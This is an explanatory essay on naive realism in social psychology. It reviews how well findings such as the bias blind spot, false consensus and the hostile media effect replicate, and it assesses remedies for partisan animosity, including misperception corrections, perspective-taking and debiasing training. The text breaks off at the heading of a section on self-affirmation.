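# Reducing naive realism: which remedies work, which findings replicate, and when calling an opponent biased is accurate

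## What naive realism claims and how well its core findings replicate

In social psychology, naive realism is the conviction that one's own view is objective and that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. Philosophers use the same name for a separate theory of perception. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward gave the psychological idea its standard form in the mid-1990s. Researchers have since used it to explain why arguments about abortion, war or the death penalty so often become arguments about the other side's honesty, and to design remedies. The case for those remedies depends partly on the findings behind them, many of which come from studies of a few dozen to a few hundred American students.

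Ross and Ward (1996) set the idea out as three tenets, which run roughly as follows in the mind of the person who holds them:

1. I see things objectively, as they are.
2. Reasonable people who have the same information will agree with me.
3. Those who do not agree are uninformed, irrational or biased.

The tenets form an argument. People who believe their own view simply reflects the facts have to explain a different view by something about the person who holds it. The mildest explanation is that the other person lacks information, which a conversation could supply. If the two still disagree after talking, the remaining explanation is bias.

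Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that self-examination helps sustain this pattern. A person who checks herself for bias finds only her reasons, because the processes that distort judgement mostly run outside awareness, and she concludes that she is unbiased. When an opponent says he has looked inward and found no bias, she gives his report little weight and instead considers whether his conclusion suits his interests or prior beliefs. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this double standard the introspection illusion. Most people still admit that they have been biased in the past, and deny it only for the judgement they are currently making.

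Introspection does not obviously help people notice or correct their biases. In a 1981 experiment by Wetzel, Wilson and Kort, summarised by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, participants rated the appearance and accent of a warm or a cold instructor. The instructor's manner affected the ratings, and telling participants to introspect while forming their impressions neither reduced this effect nor made them more aware of it.

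### The bias blind spot

If introspection works this way, people should rate themselves as less biased than others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) tested this prediction and called the result the bias blind spot. They described eight biases to Stanford undergraduates, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The students rated themselves lower. Because Stanford students might have some grounds for thinking so, Pronin and her colleagues ran two more surveys, in which students compared themselves with others in their seminar and travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with people flying from there that day. Both groups also rated themselves as less biased.

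Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey with 45 students in Hong Kong and then with 303 and 621 Americans online. They preregistered each study, recording their plan before collecting data. When they pooled the three samples (969 people), they found a gap of d = −1.00 between ratings of self and ratings of others.

Here, the statistic d is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across people. When a study compares two separate groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of −1.00 means that about 84 per cent of people rate themselves as less biased than others.

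The main finding replicates, but a supporting one does not. Pronin, Lin and Ross also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People should be able to detect these failings by introspection, so the gap between how they rate themselves and how they rate others should vanish, and in the original data it seemed to. In the larger replication samples, the gap remained (d = −0.34). FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore records the outcome as "mixed". The original samples, none larger than 91 people, were too small to distinguish a modest gap from none.

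This suggests that some of the blind spot is ordinary self-flattery, not specific to introspection. The gap was still clearly wider for biases than for the other shortcomings (d = −0.43 for the difference), as the introspection account predicts, and Pronin, Gilovich and Ross had never claimed that flattering motives play no part. Chandrashekar and colleagues also confirmed that the pattern is hard to change. They told 621 people that most of us rate our own characters too favourably and invited them to reconsider the ratings they had just given. About 82 per cent did not concede that their own ratings were too favourable. A short warning is a weak treatment, though, and longer training has worked better.

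These findings don't show whether people overrate their own objectivity, underrate everyone else's, or both.

### Expecting agreement, then exaggerating the distance

The false consensus effect is the experimental counterpart of the tenet that reasonable people will agree. Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 undergraduates one of four stories ending in a choice, such as whether to pay a traffic ticket or contest it. The students estimated what share of their peers would choose each option, then made their own choice. Those who chose the first option estimated on average that 65.7 per cent of their peers would do the same, while those who chose the second estimated that 48.5 per cent would choose the first (d = 0.79).

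*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which reran 28 published effects in many laboratories, tested two of the four stories. In the supermarket story the two estimates were 69 and 43 per cent (7,205 people, d = 1.18), and in the traffic-ticket story they were 72 and 49 per cent (7,827 people, d = 0.95). Both effects were larger than the average across the original stories. The same project, with the same kind of samples, found almost no effect when it tested the claim that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully, so its method could produce failed replications.

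Calling the consensus "false" slightly overstates the findings. A person's own choice is some evidence of what others would choose, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. When two groups' estimates about the same peers differ by 26 points, they cannot both be right, but the comparison does not show how much of that gap is error. Deciding what to do about a traffic ticket is also very different from taking a position on abortion. The experiments support the claim that people generally expect others to share their choices, but they do not test what people think of those who turn out to disagree.

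On that question, people seem to make the opposite error and overestimate how far apart the two sides are. Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross (1995) asked opposing partisans for their own views on abortion and on a racially charged killing in New York, and for their guesses about the other side's views. The guessed distance between the camps was greater than the real one. The economics paper *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (2023) defines this error, false polarization, as the difference between the perceived and the actual distance between two groups, and cites Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) as evidence that it occurs among the American public.

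A direct replication repeats the original procedure, as Klein and colleagues did. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure or outcome. A survey of what the public thinks about the two parties is a conceptual replication. It makes the general claim that people exaggerate the gap between opposing sides more credible outside the original groups. It provides less evidence about the more specific 1995 proposal that each side misjudges how the other reads the facts of a given case.

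### The hostile media effect

Naive realism also predicts how people will judge third parties. If I believe my view is simply what happened, a report that gives both views equal room will seem to me to favour my opponent. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers, and each group saw it as biased against its own side. On a scale from 1 (against Israel) to 9 (for Israel), with 5 as neutral, the pro-Israeli viewers rated the coverage 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab viewers rated it 6.7.

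Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 later studies and found an average correlation of r = 0.296 (a d of about 0.6), with larger effects among people more involved in the issue. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a preregistered meta-analysis written as a master's thesis, objects to several of their methods. One important objection is that some of the 34 studies only asked people about news coverage in general, so the two sides may have had different programmes in mind, and both sides' complaints of bias may be fair. Krismer kept only experiments in which both sides judged the same item on a scale that allowed for bias in either direction. The 46 effects from these 23 studies gave an estimate of 0.67 (on a version of d that corrects for small samples), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Krismer found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the estimate.

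The stricter selection therefore left the hostile media effect about the same size, and it is one of the more robust findings in this family. It is less clear exactly what people object to. Kaufhold (2024) showed partisan cable news to a national panel of 1,332 Americans and found that partisans judged the other side's content hostile, but not the outlets themselves. Because the news was partisan to begin with, some of those judgements may have been accurate.

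### Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979): the numbers replicate and the conclusion does not

Six years before the Beirut study, Ross and Lepper ran an experiment with Charles Lord that became the standard evidence for the claim that showing people evidence against their views only entrenches them. If that were right, most attempts to reason with opponents would backfire.

The three researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm and consistent opinions, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result and reported, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in deterrence. A second card described the method and critics'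 objections. The student then rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and again reported any change in attitude and belief.

Students on both sides rated the study that supported their view as the better one, a pattern Lord, Ross and Lepper called biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters also reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty and opponents less favourable, a pattern known as attitude polarization.

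Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the 1979 experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, using the original wording with modest updates. Of their online participants, 118 followed the 1979 design unchanged. The paper's online appendix compares the two sets of results. All figures here are points on the scale from −8 to 8.

| | 1979 (48 people) | Replication (118 people) |
|---|---|---|
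| Supporters: how much better conducted they found the pro-deterrence study | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters: how much more convincing they found it | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents: how much better conducted they found the anti-deterrence study | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Opponents: how much more convincing they found it | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Supporters: reported shift in favour of the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Opponents: reported shift against it | 1.7 | 3.1 |

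The replication succeeded by ordinary standards. Its participants' ratings of the studies differ from the original ratings by about half a point on average, which chance could explain. They reported larger shifts than participants did in 1979, possibly because they used an on-screen slider.

Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the conclusion about polarization, for two reasons. The first is that Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people how much their attitudes had changed, and people may report the change they think the evidence should have produced in someone with their views. Several later teams instead measured attitudes before and after the reading, and none found polarization.

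A more serious problem is that the 1979 study had no comparison group. Evidence causes "backlash" when it moves a person's attitude in the opposite direction from the one it supports, relative to the attitude the same person would have expressed without reading it. Nobody can observe both attitudes in one person, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect by comparing similar groups who read different things. Because everyone in the 1979 study read the same two studies, the data can't show what their attitudes would have been without that evidence.

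Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read one of six pairs of reports on the death penalty. The pairs ranged from two reports that found a deterrent effect to two that found the opposite, with mixed and inconclusive pairs in between. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the number of participants as 686 and leaves the conclusions unchanged. Reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

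Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The estimates for opponents are too small to distinguish from zero. This is unsurprising because a person who thinks execution is wrong in principle can accept that it deters crime and still oppose it.

Like the original, the experiment had no group that read nothing, so it compared different amounts of evidence. It also measured averages, which could move in the direction of the evidence even if a few people moved against it. Guess and Coppock's other two experiments help with the missing control group. After watching two videos in favour of raising the minimum wage, people who had started out against a rise named a figure about 60 cents higher than people who had seen one video from each side. For those already in favour, the difference was $1.40. In a nationally representative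 sample of 2,122 Americans, a graph about gun laws hardly shifted views on specific policies, which is unsurprising some ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, but it did not produce a backlash either. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction the evidence supported.

A result can therefore replicate even if its interpretation is wrong. Exposing the problem with the 1979 procedure took a different design, because an exact copy would have reproduced the flaw along with the results.

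Biased assimilation still holds up, but only in the narrow sense that people rate studies more highly when the results support their views. They can rate an unwelcome study lower and still learn from it, as long as they give it some weight. This may reinforce naive realism, because people who see an opponent criticize an unwelcome study are unlikely to see the small change of mind that goes with the criticism.

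### How this compares with the rest of the field

These findings replicate well compared with social science in general. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large collaborative project in *Nature*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the original direction, 49 per cent of the papers and 55 per cent of the claims replicated. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, or from a d of roughly 0.5 to 0.2. Small replication samples cannot explain the failures, because the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size.

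The blind spot, at 1.00, and false consensus, at around 1, are far from that level, and neither has shrunk on retesting. But the comparison is somewhat biased in their favor. The *Nature* project drew its papers at random before practical constraints narrowed the list, whereas replicators chose the classics of naive realism because they were famous. All the classics discussed here appeared before 2009. They also rest on simple ratings that people give within a few minutes, and effects on such ratings tend to be large. Finally, a tally of successes and failures would count Lord, Ross and Lepper simply as a success, although the conclusion that made the study famous did not replicate.

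### Four things a remedy might change

The death-penalty experiments found different results for how people rated the evidence, how much they thought their views had changed, and how much their views did change. These outcomes are easily confused, and claims that an exercise "reduces naive realism" invite the same confusion. Assessing such claims requires distinguishing at least four outcomes.

The theory starts from people's belief in their own objectivity, which researchers can measure by asking them to rate their own proneness to bias and that of others. Bias attribution to opponents is the separate judgement that the other side's view comes from distortion. A person may come to see herself as no less biased than anyone else and still think her opponents are badly biased. Warmth towards opponents is also distinct, since people are often fond of relatives whose politics they attribute to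 television. Studies usually measure warmth on a scale from cold to warm, and its absence between supporters of rival parties is called partisan animosity. Opinion on the issue itself is separate too. Guess and Coppock changed it with a few pages of evidence, but nothing in their results suggests that participants felt any less objective afterwards. The introspection illusion gives a reason to expect that they would not, because someone who has just changed her mind can look inward and find good reasons for the new view too.

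The theory is about only the first two of these. A remedy that raises warmth may be worth having, but even if it succeeds completely, it can leave a person just as sure that she sees the issue as it is.

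## Remedies that correct a person's picture of the other side

People who attribute disagreement to their opponents' bad motives often misjudge what those opponents think. An obvious remedy is to tell them their opponents' actual views. Most research on this remedy tries to correct meta-perceptions, which here means people's beliefs about how the other group sees their own.

The standard correction has three steps. Suppose a Democrat reads that her party wants equal seats on a Republican-controlled board that draws voting districts. She first guesses how much Republicans dislike the plan, say 85 out of 100. Researchers then show her the average rating Republicans actually gave, say 60. Finally, she rates how much Republicans are deliberately obstructing the plan. If she suspected obstruction because she expected strong dislike, learning that Republicans dislike the plan less than she thought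 should make her less suspicious.

### How far people overestimate hostility

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, first checked whether such guesses are wrong. In their first experiment, 408 American partisans each read one of five scenarios in which a party tried to change a rule to the other's disadvantage. Some read about their own party doing this and guessed how the other side would react, while others read about the other side doing it and gave their own reaction. The guesses were much more negative than the real reactions, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong. People who read only about "Party A" and "Party B" made the same mistake, so a contest between two groups seems to be enough to produce it.

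A further experiment, with 536 people matched to the American population on age, income and other traits, gave the same result. It also showed that people overestimate how much their own side dislikes the other party's moves, though this error was smaller. It may be worth correcting too. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, an overview of recent work, describes studies by You and Lee in which correcting people's beliefs about their own side's hostility lowered their support for partisan violence and their dislike of opponents.

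The overestimation disappeared when the acting party cooperated. Lees and Cikara gave 499 people scenarios in which a party made a concession, such as sharing control of a districting board it already ran. Participants' guesses about how warmly the other side would respond were about right. People therefore exaggerate the other side's reactions only when those reactions are hostile and the two sides are competing.

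The experiment on men and women (286 people) used scenarios such as opening a single-sex school choir to everyone. Women overestimated how much men would object, while men's guesses about women were roughly accurate. This is poor evidence that men understand women better than women understand men, because both groups guessed similar levels of hostility. Men's guesses were closer because women really were more upset. Lees and Cikara suggest this may be because men lose less from such policies.

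In the experiment that tested the correction, 1,122 partisans guessed the other side's reaction to one of the political scenarios. A control group then saw only their own guesses again, while a second group also saw the other side's real average. The second group rated the other side about 4 points lower on purposeful obstruction than the control group did, on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.7, d about 0.16). A third group also saw their own party's real average, but their ratings improved no more than the second group's. The correction worked best on people whose guesses had been least accurate, as expected if it works by removing an error.

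A week later, 73 per cent of the participants answered again, and Lees and Cikara found no effect. They say this follow-up probably had too few people to detect a small difference. They also asked about obstruction in general this time, rather than obstruction on the particular issue. The effect may have faded, or it may never have extended beyond that issue.

These findings assume that people report their own reactions accurately. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that respondents may play down how hostile they feel. If they do, some guesses that look exaggerated are accurate, and correcting them makes people underestimate the other side's hostility. A larger survey that relied on self-reports would have the same problem.

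The outcome also differs slightly from naive realism. Accusing opponents of deliberate obstruction means accusing them of bad faith. Someone can decide that the other side is sincere and still believe that bias has distorted its judgement.

### The correction outside the United States

Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries. Local teams chose the issues and the opposing groups, which were governing and opposition coalitions in some places and ethnic groups in others. In 25 countries, people overestimated the other side's hostility. The exception was Sudan, where a late change to the group labels and an unusual method of recruitment make the result hard to interpret.

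The correction was tested in only ten countries, with 4,801 people. Perceived obstruction was lower after the correction in all of them except Serbia, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, reports that the correction succeeded in 25 of 26 countries, but that is the number of countries where the overestimation was found.

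Ruggeri and colleagues call the reduction modest and similar to the American one. In their statistical model, people who had guessed accurately showed no detectable change, as expected, since the correction told them nothing new. Across the whole sample, worse guesses went with stronger suspicions of obstruction, and the correction weakened that link by a little over a quarter. Most of the link may have remained because causation also runs the other way, with people who already distrust their opponents expecting the worst of them.

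The conditions also favoured the correction, because researchers in each country tested it only on the issue where people had been most wrong. The finding replicates, but the effect is a small change in one judgement, measured moments after people saw the figures.

### Corrections and support for breaking the rules

Researchers have since asked whether corrections can also make people less willing to accept their own party breaking democratic rules. In Druckman's account, people who expect the other party to ignore court rulings or rig elections have little reason to restrain their own leaders. Learning that most opponents reject such acts removes one excuse for letting their leaders break the rules, an effect that has little to do with liking the other side.

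In the largest test, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 25 short online treatments, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 American partisans. The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected participants' beliefs about their opponents. Participants guessed how far most opponents supported such practices, then saw survey results showing much lower support. Their own support averaged 5.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than the control group's 26.5. A video of partisans discovering that they had misjudged each other lowered support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for partisan violence by 2.8 points, the largest reduction in support for violence from any treatment.

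Of the study's five treatments with "correcting" in their names, only the two just described lowered support for undemocratic practices. One of the others raised it. That treatment told people, accurately, that the average opponent would not accept disasters such as mass deaths from Covid-19 to win an election. It made people like their opponents more, but also made them more tolerant of rule-breaking by their own side. A correction close to Lees and Cikara's, about opposition to state legislation, reduced dislike of opponents but was not among the six treatments that reduced support for undemocratic practices.

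The first result of Druckman's experiment supports corrections, although the experiment is often cited against them. He asked 1,384 American partisans to guess how the average opponent would answer questions about political violence and undemocratic acts. One group then saw the real answers beside their guesses. Two other groups saw the same correction and a challenge to it. One of these groups read a warning that polls are unreliable, which cited their poor record in 2020, and the other saw evidence that put the opposing party in a worse light. All groups then answered the same questions themselves, on scales from 0 to 100.

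| What people saw | Average support for partisan violence | Average support for undemocratic acts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction alone | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and a warning about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

When unchallenged, the correction reduced support for both undemocratic acts and violence by more than a third. Adding a single paragraph that cast doubt on the correction removed nearly all of the benefit. Contrary evidence removed about two thirds of it, leaving an effect that was just detectable for undemocratic acts and undetectable for violence. The published version, *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023), rightly emphasizes robustness. Druckman does not dispute that corrections can work, but he doubts that they would hold up in politics, where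 rival politicians have every reason to challenge them.

Some of the contrary evidence was also sound research, including a study finding that over 95 per cent of the other party would vote for a candidate who took undemocratic positions. Data from Voelkel and colleagues are consistent with this. In their control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 out of 100, but willingness to vote for their own party's candidates who engaged in them averaged 52.5. A correction that reports only the 26.5 figure is true but incomplete. People also base their views of opponents on real conduct. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* gives the example of Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol.

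Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against such corrections in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. In their own preregistered experiments, with 2,846 people, they changed Americans' beliefs about the other party's demographics, its policy views and its support for undemocratic practices. These changes in belief had no consistent effect on partisan animosity or on support for violence or undemocratic practices. Some participants saw false statistics that made their opponents look worse than they had thought. They believed the statistics but did not become more hostile.

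Dias and colleagues also followed 9,810 people over time and found that their perceptions of the other party varied a great deal. They argue that beliefs this unstable are unlikely to be an important cause of hostility, and that a month of ordinary fluctuation would probably outweigh any correction. However, a poor measure would also fluctuate even if the underlying beliefs were steady. Yphtach Lelkes, a coauthor of the paper, has himself raised doubts about the measure. In a talk abstract, *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans’ attitudes*, he reports that a popular question format and inattentive respondents considerably inflate the apparent misperception of how extreme opponents are. He finds that people do badly underestimate how much opponents differ among themselves, and that correcting this error reduces animosity.

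Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers tested:

- Voelkel and colleagues, like Druckman in his first comparison, measured an unopposed correction within minutes. Both found a clear effect, and Druckman's was the larger. His negative result concerns a challenged correction, which the megastudy did not include.
- Dias and colleagues looked for consistent effects across three kinds of belief and three outcomes. The megastudy did not find consistency of that sort either. There is little reason why learning the other party's demographics should change anyone's view of political violence.

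Both teams corrected beliefs about opponents' support for undemocratic practices and then measured participants' own support, but their results differ. The megastudy found a drop of nearly 6 points, while the other team found no consistent change. The megastudy's estimate is fairly precise because each treatment had about 1,000 people, but it was also the best of 25 results, and the best of many estimates usually overstates the effect a little. Neither fact seems sufficient to explain the gap. The wording and presentation of the correction may matter more than either team's conclusions suggest.

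### Warmth, and how long it lasts

Partisan animosity is much easier to change. In the megastudy, 23 of the 25 treatments reduced it, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) found a similar average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale across 77 treatments from 25 published studies. Voelkel and colleagues calculate that American partisans' animosity rose by about 22 points between 1978 and 2016. A 5-point reduction would reverse roughly eight years of that rise.

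Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found that the gains from correcting a person's picture of the other side fade within two weeks. They then ran two large experiments to test whether giving people several treatments in one sitting, or repeating treatments over time, would work better. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting gain.

The effects of these treatments decay over time but don't all vanish. When Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 participants again after two weeks, six of the ten treatments they retested still detectably reduced animosity. On average, treatments that had worked at first kept about a third of their effect on animosity, but only 7 per cent of their effect on support for undemocratic practices, the outcome on which corrections had done best.

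Sean Westwood, quoted in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), blames political and media systems that reward outrage with votes and viewers. This could plausibly explain why the effects fade, and Druckman's experiment shows how little opposition it takes to cancel a correction, but neither study measured what participants saw in the following two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues never expected the effects of one short exposure to last. They propose working through social media feeds, political leaders and schools instead. The failure of repeated treatments is evidence against simply giving people more of them, but it does not show whether changing what people see every day would help.

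Treatments that reduce animosity do not necessarily reduce support for undemocratic practices or violence. Voelkel and colleagues surveyed academics and practitioners, who expected a correlation of about 0.5 between treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on support for undemocratic practices. The actual correlation was 0.25, and the correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for violence was almost exactly zero.

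### Imagining a view and asking about it

Perspective-taking means imagining another person's point of view. Unlike a correction, it doesn't require anyone to have surveyed the other side, and it is probably the most common advice given to people who cannot understand each other. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people whether perspective-taking would improve performance on various tests of understanding others, and about 68 per cent thought it would.

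Eyal, Steffel and Epley then ran 25 experiments. Participants judged emotions from faces, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones, detect lies and predict a partner's preferences, with or without instructions to put themselves in the other person's place. The instructions did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it. They did make people rely less on their own views, but that helps only if the other person's views are different and what people guess instead is closer to the truth. In an earlier study of married couples, people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them.

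The last experiment compared imagining another person's perspective with asking about it, or "perspective-getting". One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. The control group got an average of 4.9 ratings exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about all the statements got 8.6. People who could ask about only half the statements improved on that half but not on the rest.

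Asking people their opinions helped participants predict them, but participants barely noticed the benefit. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence was 7.1 among those who had imagined an opponent's reasoning and 7.6 among those who had asked about everything, a difference that chance could explain. A person who has imagined an opponent's reasoning in detail may feel as well informed as someone who has heard it.

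The results from couples may not apply to political opponents, because Eyal and colleagues deliberately avoided cases in which the two sides are known to disagree. In those cases, moving away from one's own opinion improves accuracy without any insight into the other person. But partisans already tend to exaggerate the distance between the camps, as Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross found in 1995, so imagining a mind very unlike their own could make them less accurate.

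Imagining an opponent can also make people less open to the opponent's view. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019), in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, asked people to generate arguments for a position they rejected, which usually softens attitudes. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants, those who took the perspective of someone who held the position became less receptive to it than those who only listed arguments. The researchers suggest that people who imagine a typical opponent produce arguments that appeal to the opponent's values, then find those arguments unconvincing. The effect was smaller when the imagined opponent shared the participant's general values. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, arguing the other side without imagining anyone seemed to help.

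The megastudy allows a rough comparison between imagining opponents and encountering them. Asking people to answer political questions again as if they had been born into different circumstances reduced animosity by 1.8 points, one of the weakest effects in the study. The strongest treatment, a video of British strangers who got on well despite disagreeing about politics, reduced it by 10.5 points. Videos of Americans talking about what others might overlook about them reduced it by 9 points. Even a little information about a real person may help. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024) reports that learning that just one opponent condemns obvious wrongs made people more willing to work with opponents and less inclined to dehumanize them.

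These treatments differ in format as well as in whether the opponent is real, and a well-made film has advantages over a writing exercise. Participants were also paid to be attentive, and Voelkel and colleagues leave open whether the same approaches would work elsewhere. Hearing an opponent's reasons is also not enough by itself to produce warmth. One treatment gave people the story behind an opponent's position, such as a supporter of gun control whose friend was shot dead by someone who had bought a gun without a proper background check. Such a story should challenge naive realism, because it explains disagreement by something other than ignorance or bias. The treatment reduced animosity by only 2 points, and the megastudy did not measure whether participants came to see the opponent as less biased.

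## Remedies that target confidence in one's own objectivity

A person can know what her opponents think and still be sure that their views come from bias and hers from the facts. Correcting misperceptions of the other side therefore doesn't address this confidence. Researchers have tried to reduce it by teaching people about bias, making them feel secure enough to admit error, and training intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge is limited.

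### Teaching people about the bias

The simplest approach is to explain naive realism to people and let them notice it in themselves. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin argue in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that because people are often unaware of their biases, learning about one should lead them to look for it, find it and try to correct it.

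Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, randomly assigned people to read either a short description of naive realism or a neutral text, then asked how open they were to the other side's account of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Jewish Israelis took part in one study and Palestinian citizens of Israel in another. In both, the description made hawks more open but had no such effect on doves. In a third study, again with Jewish Israelis, hawks who read about the bias were also better than doves at recognising it in themselves.

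This is a little surprising, since the people most committed to their side's story should find it hardest to see their own naive realism. Perhaps hawks had more of the bias to find. Doves were also more open to begin with, which left them less room to improve. Openness was also self-reported, and people who have just read that dismissing other views is a bias can guess which answer looks better.

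López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) ran a conceptual replication of the Israeli study in Almería, a province in south-eastern Spain with many Moroccan immigrants. The replication is not fully independent, because Eran Halperin worked on both projects. The Israeli text had explained how naive realism makes conflicts worse, with examples such as Northern Ireland. The Spanish text described only the bias, in the hope that a text that didn't mention groups would not make prejudiced readers defensive. Participants then rated their acceptance of Moroccans' cultural differences (such as whether it irritated them to hear Moroccans speak their own language) and their willingness to hear the Moroccan view of integration.

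| Study | People | Effect on acceptance (d) | Effect on openness (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 237 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Second | 234 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Third | 373 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Additional | 331 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average | 1,175 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

All eight estimates are positive, but only three are statistically significant on their own: acceptance in the first and third studies, and openness in the second. The averages are small but distinguishable from zero.

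In the second study, the text increased openness only among people with medium or high prejudice, much as it had worked only on hawks in Israel. The third study did not show this pattern. When López-Rodríguez and her colleagues combined the three studies that had measured prejudice (938 people), the text's effect no longer differed significantly between more and less prejudiced participants. Subgroup effects often disappear because each subgroup is smaller than the full sample and researchers can divide a sample in many ways. The Israeli result may be more reliable, but the Spanish studies do not support it.

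Even these small average effects may be overestimates. The researchers excluded people who read the text too quickly or could not summarise its ideas. In the first two studies the control group read nothing, so nobody in it could fail these checks. Across all four studies, 472 people remained in the group that read about naive realism and 703 in the control group. If careful readers are more tolerant anyway, the group that read about naive realism would look more accepting even if the text had no effect. However, the two groups had similar levels of prejudice before the second and third studies, and adjusting for prejudice changed the results little. The researchers had not preregistered their analyses.

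In the third study, people who had read about naive realism also rated themselves less favorably compared with others (2.94 against 3.15 on a five-point scale). But they agreed just as much as the other participants with statements such as "I analyze reality better than most people do", which is close to the first tenet of naive realism. So the text seems to have made people slightly more modest in general without reducing their confidence in how well they analyze reality.

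Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, targeted the introspection illusion, the supposed cause of the bias blind spot. They found evidence of the illusion, then had students read an article on how much human behaviour happens automatically, outside awareness. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of student notes on Pronin's work, these students showed no blind spot.

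That is a much better result than Chandrashekar and colleagues got from a short warning, and it makes sense if introspection is the problem. It still needs a large replication, because a small sample can hide a modest gap, as happened in the original blind-spot study. The introspection explanation is also in some doubt. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested it against two rivals and found most support for the idea that the blind spot comes largely from how people interpret the experiments' questions. If they are right, a lesson on introspection may change students' answers more than how they see themselves.

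The strongest evidence that teaching can have a lasting effect comes from *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), a study funded by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers trained people in a single session to avoid the bias blind spot and two other biases. Of the 243 people who completed the session, 83 watched a 30-minute video that defined the biases, acted them out and suggested ways to counter them. The other 160 spent about an hour playing a detective game in which they searched for a missing neighbour. The game let players make biased decisions, then showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice.

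| Reduction in the bias blind spot since before training (d) | Immediately | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Video | 0.49 | 0.49 |

These effects are large by the standards of this field and hardly faded, whereas most of the gains from correcting people's beliefs about their opponents disappeared within two weeks. People who watched the video learned to recognise and name the biases better than people who played the game, but their own blind spots shrank less. This fits the introspection account rather well, since people who are only given a definition look inward for the bias and find nothing, while players get feedback on their own biased decisions. The game was also twice as long as the video, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

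The main weakness is that the study had no untrained control group. Random assignment shows that the game worked better than the video, but not how much better either was than no training. People may rate themselves more modestly the second time they take such a test, particularly after being told that rating oneself as less biased than others is a bias. The eight-week results make this less likely but do not rule it out, and only 196 of the 243 people provided them. The blind-spot test also compared people with their peers, and nobody asked the players whether they now thought their political opponents were less biased.

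### Self-affirmation

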